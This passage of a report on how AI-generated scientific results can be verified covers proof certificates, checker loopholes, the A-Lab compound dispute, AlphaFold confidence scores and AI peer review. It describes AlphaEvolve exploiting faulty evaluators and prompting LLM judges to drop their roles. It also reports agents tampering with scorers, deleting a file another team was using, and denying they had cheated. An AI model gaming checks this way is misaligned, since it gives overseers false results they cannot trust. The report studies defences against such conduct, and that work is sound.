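Bai and colleagues also say that translating a problem from ordinary language into the original model needs separate validation. If a hospital asks for a fair rota and the model only minimises overtime, RPX will preserve the wrong goal.

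### When a partial certificate is enough

A solver usually improves its best solution and its proven limit as it runs. The user can stop it at any point and keep a valid certificate for the remaining gap. Cheung and colleagues checked such certificates from runs that had hit their time or file-size limits.

Suppose a delivery plan costs £1.02 million a year, and a certificate proves that no plan costs less than £1 million. If fuel prices could easily change the total by 5%, closing the remaining 2% gap would waste computing time. Even if the plan came from an AI system that nobody understands, the company would know that a better plan could save at most £20,000 a year.

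The same percentage can matter much more elsewhere. If a kidney exchange arranges 100 transplants and the proven limit is 102, two more patients might be able to receive a kidney. Percentages can also mislead. The laboratory's plan is worth 11 measurements and the limit is 12, so the gap is about 9%. If the laboratory also counted 989 measurements it already had, the figures would be 1,000 and 1,001 and the gap would be only 0.1%, although it could still be missing one measurement.

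Some questions need a complete answer. An engineer who asks whether any input can make a chip fail can't use a proof that covers 98% of cases. But in basic science, a partial answer can still be useful. John Conway and Simon Kochen found a Kochen–Specker set with 31 directions decades ago, so the new lower bound shows that the smallest set has between 25 and 31 directions.

### Will checking stay affordable?

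Most of the published measurements come from problems that solvers finish quickly. Koops and colleagues, for example, kept only problems solved within an hour. RoundingSat's worst ratio of checking time to solving time was 19. At that ratio, checking a one-hour run takes 19 hours, but checking a one-month run would take 19 months.

Researchers could find out whether the ratio gets worse by running solvers for an hour, a day and a month on families of problems that come in many sizes. If the ratio stayed roughly constant, overseers could plan for it, and could shorten the wait by dividing the work among many processors. If it rose steadily, they would need a way to check proofs without reading them in full. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) describes one, in which the checker questions the solver about its proof. The checker's work grows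 with the size of the problem instead of the length of the proof, and on larger problems the checker was about a thousand times faster than a program that read the whole proof. But it has to assume that the solver holds something in the form of a proof, though not that the proof is correct.

It would also help to repeat Green and colleagues' experiment with checking time included in the score the AI tries to improve. If the average advantage rose from 5 back towards 12, slow checking would mostly result from what the AI was asked to do, and overseers could fix it by changing the instructions. If the advantage stayed near 5, that would suggest that some of the fastest ways to find an answer produce proofs that are slow to check.

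## Whether checks hold when an AI searches for ways to pass them

A false proof could not have helped Green and colleagues' AI-written SAT solvers, because a formally verified checker would have rejected it. Many scientific checks are less reliable. They catch most mistakes people make by accident, but an AI system may try thousands of candidates and keep whatever passes, and such a search tends to find the mistakes a check misses.

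### Sound checkers, faulty checkers and scores

If a checker is sound, an AI can pass it only by giving a correct answer. In the divisor example, 41 is the only positive output the checker accepts for 943 and 697, however long a program searches for another.

A program can implement a sound check incorrectly, as several of the checkers Colbrook and Philipp examined did. Rounding is a common cause. By Fermat's Last Theorem, 1782¹² + 1841¹² can't equal 1922¹², but on a calculator that shows ten digits both come to 2.541210259 × 10³⁹. Numbers chosen at random would almost never produce such a match, but a writer for *The Simpsons* found these by running a program that searched for near misses. Exact arithmetic exposes the error, since the sum is odd and 1922¹² is even.

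A heuristic score is even easier to exploit, because a good score doesn't guarantee a correct result even when the score is implemented perfectly. For example, an AI system told to minimise a quantum state's V-score instead of its energy could settle on the wrong eigenstate and report a perfect score.

### Why search is worse than bad luck

Suppose an AI system produces a million candidate results, of which one in 1,000 is valid. A checker accepts every valid candidate and 0.1% of the invalid ones, which comes to 1,000 valid candidates and 999 invalid ones. About half of the results it accepts are therefore invalid, even though it classifies 99.9% of all candidates correctly.

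The 0.1% is an average over the mistakes this system happens to make. Suppose the invalid candidates that get through all contain very large numbers, which the checker rounds badly. If the system learns from what passes, it will propose more candidates with very large numbers. Once 10% of its invalid candidates pass, the unchanged checker accepts 99,900 false results along with the 1,000 valid ones, so 99% of what it accepts is false.

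Repeated attempts also make a false claim more likely to pass a check. If each attempt to prove the same false claim has a 0.1% chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000.

A sound checker never accepts an invalid result, no matter how many attempts an AI makes. More search can only find more valid results or waste time.

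A statistical certificate can also withstand a long search if the checker allows for the number of attempts. Twenty rounds of the random test for matrix products let a wrong answer through less than once in a million times, so the chance that any of 1,000 wrong answers passes is at most 0.1%. Ten more rounds would reduce that chance about a thousandfold. But the checker must choose its random vector after it receives the answer. If the AI knew that the vector would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of a two-by-two matrix, because the test would check only the first column.

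### Loopholes that AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, shows this problem clearly because it is built to raise a score. A language model rewrites a program, an evaluator runs each new version and scores its output, and the next round starts from the better versions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers to most of them and improved on several. In eleven dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres all touching a central one, one more than the previous record.

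Georgiev and colleagues say that the choice of verifier (their word for the evaluator) is critical to the quality of the results. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some of these flaws came from testing a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere.

Their first problem went wrong in a similar way. It asks how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. The score is the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had already proved that the score can't exceed 0.411. The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the areas numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and scored above the proven limit.

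If they tried the problem again, the researchers would allow only bounded step functions, which are flat on intervals of a fixed width and had worked well on related problems. The area under a step function is a simple sum, so it doesn't have to be estimated. The overlap changes linearly with the shift between consecutive multiples of the step width, so its smallest value must occur at one of those multiples or at the end of the range. The evaluator can check all of these points, so a search can't exploit the shifts between them.

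In another case the arithmetic was fine but the scoring rule was wrong. The problem was to find how few triangles a large graph can contain if it has a given share of all possible lines. If the points form two equal groups, and each point is joined to every point in the other group, the graph has half of the possible lines and no triangles. With three equal groups, it has two thirds of the lines and 2/9 of the possible triangles. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 example graphs. The evaluator plotted them, joined neighbouring examples with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath.

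The mistake was to join the examples with straight lines. Halfway between these two examples, at 7/12 of the possible edges, the straight line gives a triangle share of 0.111. But every graph with that many edges has a share of at least 0.119, because the true curve bulges upwards between the two examples. AlphaEvolve spaced its examples to cut off as much of the bulge as possible, and its score beat the true optimum. The team had not told it what the problem was, so it could find the loophole without knowing that it was one.

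To repair the rule, the researchers used two facts about all large graphs. Removing lines never adds triangles, and adding lines raises the triangle share by at most three times the rise in the line share. At a line share of 7/12, the first fact gives an upper limit of 2/9, or 0.222, from the example on the right. The second gives 3 × 1/12, or 0.25, from the example on the left. The lower of these limits is still much too high, but it is never below the true value, and more examples tighten it. With this limit as the score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

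Language models were especially weak evaluators. In a logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve had to question three guards, some of whom might lie, to find a prize of $110. Inexpensive language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve found questions that should win the full prize every time, but the guards misunderstood them and the average winnings were $83. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then told the guards to abandon their roles and tell the truth, which raised the winnings to $110, but the score no longer measured skill at the puzzle. An AI that is rewarded for good reviews of its papers could manipulate an AI reviewer in the same way.

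However, a surprisingly good score is sometimes legitimate, and dismissing it as cheating can leave a researcher's mistake undiscovered. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants satisfied an inequality. AlphaEvolve's results contradicted this, and the researchers found that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions.

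### Perfect scores on a weak set of tests

Some claims cover infinitely many cases, but an evaluator that runs examples can test only a few. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a tiling problem on square grids and scored its programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. One program was optimal for all such grids but inconsistent for other sizes.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes a longer struggle with this problem. Geometers want to remove singularities, points where a curve or surface crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip, by repeating a step called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a quantity that keeps falling until the singularities are gone. In the earlier example of a program that must stop, 11x + y served this purpose. No general ranking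 function is known for number systems in which adding 1 to itself a prime number of times gives zero.

Bérczi had AlphaEvolve search for a function whose value would fall as a singularity got simpler, using 26 measurements of each singularity in a simplified simulation. Because progress in these number systems can stall, the value only had to reach a new low at least once every five steps. In early runs, some candidates exploited measurements that revealed how much time had passed. A function such as "1,000 minus the number of steps taken" falls at every step, whether or not the singularity is getting simpler. Bérczi then restricted the inputs to measurements of the current state and tested that the same input always gave the same output.

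After 26 hours, AlphaEvolve found a function that met the condition on all 71 test singularities. A second version, which used whole numbers so that it could not keep decreasing forever, also passed all 71. GPT-5.2 Pro then found a singularity, of the same dimension and over the same kind of number system, on which the second version failed. Bérczi added this counterexample and others to make a set of 100, and about four hours later AlphaEvolve found a new function that passed them all. Bérczi conjectures that it works beyond those 100, but warns that a perfect score can result from a weak test suite.

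AlphaEvolve kept this function because it passed these tests, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be if someone had fixed the function first and then drawn the 100 singularities at random. In that case, a perfect score would be good evidence, because a function that failed on 3% of such cases would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 100. To see why selection matters, suppose 1,000 useless functions each have an even chance of passing any given test. With ten tests, about one function will pass them all, and a search that keeps the best scorer will select it.

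Testing the function on cases not used in the search would restore the statistical guarantee, but only until someone used the results to choose another function. Showing that the function works for every singularity would still require a proof.

### How often AI agents cheat

Developers can also try to build AI systems that don't look for loopholes. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

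Cheating rates differ widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a file that another team was still using.

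These tasks are far from scientific research, and the rates don't show how often a cheat would get past a good checker. A low rate is also less reassuring in a large search. If an AI system cheats in 0.8% of 10,000 attempts, it cheats 80 times. If one of those 80 attempts gets an impossibly high score, a search that keeps the highest-scoring attempt will choose it over thousands of honest ones.

Cybersecurity tests come closer to measuring the share of accepted results that are not genuine. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task legitimately only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Strict warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often under some of the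 warnings.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All of them cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI used another AI model to detect cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model can miss cases. It also warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If the rate of detected cheating falls, models could therefore be cheating less or hiding it better.

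### Building a checker that withstands search

The most direct remedy for rounding errors is to compute with exact fractions, or with intervals that are certain to contain the true value. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator they call "leaky", which used rounded arithmetic, with a slower one that used fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they needed fractions and extra precision just to define the evaluator.

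A rigorous check can preserve most of a result. In one problem, AlphaEvolve searched for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different directions. The team estimated the volume of its best solid at 1.84. They also moved the solid through the corridor in very small steps and counted only the parts that provably stayed inside throughout. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, still above the estimate of 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

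Exact checks can narrow the search, though. To test exactly whether points lie on lines, the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. Some arrangements of points and lines can't be drawn that way, so AlphaEvolve could not have found them. One compromise is to guide the search with a fast, rough score and apply an exact check to the results. Loopholes in the rough score would waste computing time, but the exact check would reject the false results.

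Another remedy is a second, independently written checker. AlphaEvolve also looked for ways to overlap thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. The team measured the area with a geometry library, then confirmed it by sampling points across the plane. In the example with a million candidates, a second checker with the same 0.1% error rate would reduce the false acceptances from 999 to about one if the two checkers' errors were unrelated. It might not remove any if the people who wrote the checkers had misread the specification in the same way.

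Researchers can also fix the problem statement before the search begins and prevent the AI from changing it. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) describes the evaluator as "immutable mathematics". AlphaEvolve could rewrite the function that proposed answers, but not the code that defined and scored the problem. Where the labels on a graph or table should make no difference, the evaluator typically shuffled them at random several times and kept the worst or nearly the worst score, so a program gained little by exploiting one labelling. A problem statement that the AI can't change may still be wrong, and Bérczi closed loopholes between runs. Each such change defines a new problem, so the old scores no longer count.

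The strongest remedy is a formally verified checker, or a proof that Lean can check. Georgiev and colleagues obtained a Lean proof for one of AlphaEvolve's constructions, a small set of points that contains a line in every direction of a finite three-dimensional space. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof that the construction works in general, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof in 2025, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. AI systems have since written much longer Lean proofs, including one of Fermat's Last Theorem, so overseers could now ask for Lean proofs more often.

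A Lean proof also solves the problem of weak test suites, because it covers every case in the statement, not just those someone thought to test. But if someone had defined the triangle problem in Lean using straight lines between examples, AlphaEvolve's false optimum could have had a valid proof.

### Testing checkers against deliberate attack

Researchers have used all four remedies in real searches, but mostly to close loopholes they had already noticed, so this use doesn't show how many they missed. The triangle problem is some of the best evidence that the remedies work, since the same kind of search failed before the repair and reached the known answer after it. For most scientific problems, nobody knows the answer in advance, so a subtler error might go unnoticed.

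A direct test would reward an AI system for getting false claims accepted. Researchers could choose claims they know to be false, such as a wrong solution to an equation that has been solved exactly, and let the system make 1,000, 100,000 and then 10 million attempts against each checker. They could compare rounded arithmetic with interval arithmetic, one checker with two, and ordinary code with formally verified code. If false acceptances kept appearing as the number of attempts grew, the checker would be unsafe for large searches, even if it had an excellent record of catching accidental errors. A formally verified checker should accept no false claims, and if it did accept one, that would point to a bug in the parts that people still have to trust.

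The same experiment could show whether AI-written checkers are independent enough to be worth combining. Several AI systems could each write a checker from the same specification, and researchers could count how many false certificates two checkers both accept. If that number were close to what we would expect from independent errors, a second checker would be an inexpensive safeguard. If most of the checkers accepted the same false certificates, the money would be better spent on formally verifying one checker.

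## How AI results are judged in fields without certificates

A chemist who makes a new compound, or a doctor who tests a drug, can't attach a certificate to the result. They can supply measurements, but their claims usually cover more than they measured. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver damage. If the drug caused liver damage in 3 of every 1,000 patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of no cases in a trial of this size, so the result can't rule out lower rates. Even this limit holds only if future patients resemble the ones in the trial.

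These fields also lack theorems that link an easy check to the truth, like the ones for variational energies and, when the stability constant is known, residuals. For example, the crystal structure that best fits an X-ray pattern from a powder may not be the powder's actual structure. Scientists therefore have to rely on tests, and Zitnik points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

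### The A-Lab's compounds

In November 2023, a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced results from the A-Lab, where machine-learning software directs robots that mix, heat and analyse powders. Chemistry World reports that the A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and produced 41 supposedly new compounds out of 58 attempted.

The software identified each product by X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly at the angle θ for which λ = 2d sin θ, so a crystal produces a characteristic set of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, a program adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated peaks match the measured ones as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch resembles a residual, but it has no stability constant, because two different crystals can produce nearly the same peaks.

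Suppose the software predicts a compound with alternating layers of iron and chromium, but in the real powder the two metals are mixed at random in every layer. The ordered version repeats every two layers instead of every one, which adds extra peaks. An iron atom has 26 electrons and a chromium atom has 24, and X-rays scatter from electrons, so the extra peaks are only about

((26 − 24)/(26 + 24))² = 0.16%

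as strong as the main ones, ignoring the effects of angle. They could easily disappear into the noise. The program would then report a good fit to the predicted compound when the robots had made a disordered mixture, which chemists might have known about for decades.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the A-Lab's products in March 2024 and concluded that none was a new material. They considered automated Rietveld refinement unreliable and criticised the predictions for neglecting disorder in the materials. According to VentureBeat, Ceder conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples", but said that the aim had been to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do.

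In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They dropped one of the 41 compounds because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. They then re-analysed the diffraction patterns for the other 40 by hand, which confirmed 36 identifications and left four inconclusive.

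The correction withdraws the claim of novelty but keeps most of the identifications. The A-Lab team did the re-analysis itself, using the same diffraction data as before, and outside reviewers assessed it. An outside laboratory could provide stronger evidence for the identifications by making the compounds again and examining them with another technique. No measurement of a powder can establish novelty, because that depends on what other chemists have already made. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, April 2026) still says only that some of the compounds "may be new to science".

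Some later systems are more cautious. In 2024, Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool described mobile robots that examine each reaction with two instruments, a mass spectrometer and a nuclear magnetic resonance machine. A reaction has to pass both tests, and the robots repeat promising reactions before building on them. Members of the A-Lab team have since written a program called Dara, which lists several possible explanations of a diffraction pattern so that a chemist can see when the data fit more than one.

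### Confidence scores for protein structures

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This score estimates how well the predicted structure would do on lDDT, a test that requires the true structure.

For each amino acid, the test takes the distances to all the others within 15 ångströms (an ångström is about the width of an atom), finds the share that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four shares. If an amino acid has ten neighbours in that range and the prediction gets 5, 8, 9 and 10 of the distances right at the four tolerances, it scores (50 + 80 + 90 + 100)/4 = 80. A pLDDT of 80 therefore doesn't mean that the structure has an 80% chance of being correct.

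On average, the scores are well calibrated. DeepMind compared predicted and actual scores for 10,795 protein chains and found that the best straight line through them was

actual score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17.

A chain with a predicted score of 90 would have an actual score of about 89 on average. But the correlation was 0.76, so the predicted scores accounted for only about 58% of the variation in the actual ones, and an individual prediction can be much worse than its score suggests.

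Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data in 2023. Even AlphaFold's highest-confidence predictions had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and about one in ten of these predictions had substantial errors. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. An error of one or two ångströms may not matter to a biologist who wants to know a protein's general shape, but it could mislead someone designing a drug to fit a pocket in the protein's surface.

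The score also leaves out some things that biologists want to know. Because it covers only nearby amino acids, a prediction can score highly throughout even if it puts two rigid parts of a protein at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold provides a separate score for this. Other proteins switch between two structures. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested 98 of these in 2022 and found that 94% of AlphaFold's predictions matched one of the known structures but not the other. AlphaFold still gave moderate to high confidence to 74% of the amino acids that change structure. The prediction in such a case may be accurate, but it would be a mistake to assume that the protein has only one structure.

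Like other heuristic scores, AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, becomes less reliable when someone searches for high values. Protein designers at the University of Washington searched for sequences that AlphaFold would confidently fold into chosen shapes, but most of the resulting proteins were insoluble when produced in bacteria. The designers then used a different network, ProteinMPNN, to generate new sequences for the same shapes, and most of those proteins were soluble. AlphaFold's confidence had been calibrated on natural proteins, which evolution had already selected to work in cells.

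### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

The company asked its agents to look for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search covered a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, which most reports round to 950 agents. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it. Together, the agents scored 3,564 candidate families of partner proteins and sent 19 reports to human scientists.

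One agent noticed a repeating pattern while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. Before reporting it, the agent counted the repeats, looked for similar arrangements in known systems and checked earlier publications. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array with 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat. The array resembles those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

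Anyone with the DNA sequence can confirm that the repeats exist. They are also very unlikely to be a coincidence, even in such a large search. Suppose the repeat is 20 letters long and DNA is a random string of its four letters. Two given stretches would match with probability 1/4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. There are about 2.5 trillion pairs of stretches in 200,000 regions of 5,000 letters each, so about two pairs would match by chance. But the chance that at least one region contains three matching copies is only about three in a billion.

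However, real DNA isn't random, and cells sometimes duplicate stretches of it by mistake, so a repeat can be genuine and do nothing. The evidence that this one does something comes from experiments. Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Published measurements of one phage show that these short RNAs made up to 8% of all its RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the team still has to show that the enzyme is active and acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for.

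Biologists disagreed about whether this was enough to call a discovery. Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does (*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, 2026). The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the work "genuinely intriguing" (Recul, *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?*, 2026). Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota considered the results preliminary and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing.

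Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team had already found the same system but had not published it. He had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account and wondered whether the model had learned from them, though he says he can't show that it did. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' input and that its biology team had no access to such records, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*.

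If Mestre's team and Claude found the system independently, Anthropic's claim to be first is weaker but the evidence for the finding is stronger. If information passed from one to the other, their agreement adds no evidence. An outsider can't tell which happened by examining the DNA.

It is also hard to judge how autonomous the search was. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that these systems are good at grunt work when experts direct them. To assess Anthropic's claim, an outsider would need the original brief, the agents' logs, information about the model's training in biology, and the reasons people chose to pursue this report out of the 19.

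### A growing backlog of untested ideas

Each of those 19 reports could need months of laboratory work. Many scientists now have more ideas than they can test, according to *AI in Science*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The study surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the researchers said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as physical experiments, over the past two years. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41%.

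The researchers also reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI, but 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), the study's co-leader, Mihai Codreanu, said that the share was highest in health and the life sciences. In fields that study physical things, checking an AI's prediction often means doing the experiment.

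These are researchers' own estimates. The survey recruited them through online panels, so frequent AI users may be over-represented. Google also sells the tools the study is about, though a growing backlog does not obviously make those tools look good.

The study didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, which makes the backlog hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and AI increases its supply from ten to forty. The extra ideas will lead to more discoveries only if the scientists can tell which ten are the most promising, since otherwise they may as well choose at random. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help with the choice, for example by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would first have to check whether high-scoring hypotheses succeed more often than low-scoring ones.

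### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

Asking an AI to review a paper is much cheaper than repeating the experiments in it. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) examined automated reviews of 103 papers written by FARS, the automated research system mentioned at the start of this report. The reviewer gave 78 of the papers (75.7%) a score between 5 and 6, which Pal and Mueller class as acceptable.

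They also found that low-scoring papers attracted more complaints about weak comparisons, missing related work and inadequate statistics. The scores and complaints came from the same reviews, so they would probably agree even if the reviewer were wrong about the papers. The pattern therefore may not show that the reviewer recognises poor methods. Pal and Mueller warn that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors of the systems they review, and they use the scores only to help people decide what to read.

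To measure how well a reviewer detects flaws, researchers need papers whose flaws they already know. In a 2025 project called BadScientist, an AI system wrote papers around invented results and submitted them to AI reviewers. The reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers written with the most successful strategy. They often noticed signs of fabrication but recommended acceptance anyway. When asked directly to detect fabricated papers, they did little better than chance. The best models have improved a great deal since then, so current reviewers may do better, but the AI systems writing the papers are also more capable.

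Human reviewers often miss major errors. When researchers at the *BMJ* inserted nine major errors into papers and sent them to the journal's reviewers, the reviewers found fewer than three on average. An AI reviewer could therefore be a useful addition even if it misses most errors. It can point to a faulty calculation for a person to confirm. Neither human nor AI reviewers can detect an invented measurement if the numbers are plausible and nobody has the original data.

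### Is an experiment a certificate?

An experimental scientist might reply that experiments have always served as certificates in these fields. Anyone can test a prediction that a compound melts at 80 degrees by heating it, whether the prediction came from a person or an AI.

Experiments can test AI predictions regardless of how the AI made them, but unlike a sound checker, they sometimes accept false claims. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and experiments confirm 80% of the true hypotheses and, by chance, 5% of the false ones. They will confirm 40 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the confirmed hypotheses are false. If a company announces only the successes, readers see 88 confirmed discoveries and don't know about the 912 failures.

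People can also misinterpret the results of an experiment that worked. The A-Lab's diffraction machines recorded real peaks, and the argument was about which crystals had produced them.

An overseer can get closer to a certificate by choosing which results to test. Suppose an AI laboratory claims to have made 1,000 compounds. The overseer picks 50 at random, and an outside laboratory confirms all of them. If 6% or more of the 1,000 claims were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 50 would be less than 5%. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 6% are wrong. This gives a statistical certificate for the whole batch after testing a twentieth of it, assuming that the outside laboratory's measurements are correct.

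### Replication, registration and other substitutes

Scientists have several ways to make an experimental result more trustworthy. Each deals with particular kinds of error.

| Substitute | What it helps rule out | What it can miss | Typical cost | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Chance results and one laboratory's mistakes | Flaws in a method that both laboratories use | At least as much as the original experiment | Months or years |
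| Registered prediction | Choosing a hypothesis or analysis to fit the data | Faulty measurements | A few hours of work | The time until the experiment is done |
| Blinded test | Judgements influenced by the expected answer | Errors that affect every sample equally | Someone to label the samples in code | Usually little |
| Agreement between different methods | Flaws specific to one method | An assumption that the methods share | A second instrument and someone to run it | Days to months |
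| Complete records | Hidden failures and undisclosed help | Wrong measurements that someone recorded faithfully | Storage, and time to read them | Little, until someone has to read them |

Replication works well when errors are due to chance. If a second laboratory repeats the 88 positive experiments in the example above, it will confirm about 32 of the 40 true hypotheses and only two or three of the 48 false ones. The share of positive results that are true rises from 46% to 93%. But if the false results came from a contaminated chemical that both laboratories bought from the same supplier, the second laboratory could confirm all of them.

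Replication is also slow. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and had completed 50 of them after eight years. Where the original papers had reported a positive effect, the typical replication found one 85% smaller. None of the papers described an experiment in enough detail for the team to design a replication without asking the original scientists for more information. An AI system could record every step automatically, which would remove this particular obstacle.

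Registering a prediction takes little work, because researchers only have to write it down and give it to a third party before seeing the result. Structural biologists have done this since 1994 in a competition called CASP. The organisers collect protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published, and competitors predict them from the proteins' sequences alone. AlphaFold 2's success at CASP in 2020 convinced biologists that it was accurate, which its own confidence scores could not have done.

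Medicine provides some evidence that registration matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance. Other changes, such as better standard treatments that were harder to improve on, might explain part of the difference.

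An AI-designed protein is a prediction made before the test, since the designer has to choose the sequence before anyone can make the protein. Anthropic had two outside laboratories test whether proteins designed by Claude bound to their targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Anthropic and one of the laboratories, Adaptyv, released the sequences and experimental data, so others can make the proteins and repeat the tests. These tests are better evidence than a confidence score, but they would be stronger if the laboratories had not known which proteins were Claude's and if Anthropic had registered the full list of designs and the success criteria in advance.

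Blinding matters most when someone has to make a judgement. A 2012 review of clinical trials found that assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment exaggerated its benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by an average of 36%. Software could be blinded too. If a program that identifies crystals has no information about which compound the robots were meant to make, that information can't bias its result.

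A second method is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei instead of electrons, and iron nuclei scatter them about 2.6 times as strongly as chromium nuclei. In the example of alternating layers, the extra peaks would be about 20% as strong as the main ones, compared with 0.16% for X-rays, so neutron diffraction could easily distinguish the ordered compound from the disordered one. But it requires a reactor or a particle accelerator, and scientists may wait months for a turn. Running a second X-ray program on the same data would be much easier, but would help less if the peaks are too faint for any program to detect.

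Complete records can reveal reasons to doubt a result, though they can't show that it is true. Anthropic has described how agents working with virus databases can treat partial genomes as complete or miss relevant records because of inconsistent labels. Someone with the agent's search history could notice these errors, which a reader of the final paper might never see. Anthropic says its research software, Claude Science, keeps an "auditable history" of how it produced each output. This history would be more useful to an outside overseer if it also included abandoned attempts and the producer couldn't edit it.

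These precautions work best in combination. If the A-Lab team had searched the literature for each compound, confirmed a random sample with neutrons and asked another laboratory to repeat a few syntheses, it would probably have avoided most of the dispute. These checks would have taken much longer than 17 days. An overseer has to decide whether such a delay is worthwhile based on how people intend to use the result. A few mistakes are tolerable when a chemist is choosing the next powder to study, but not when a company is about to give a drug to patients.

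### How to find out which substitutes are enough

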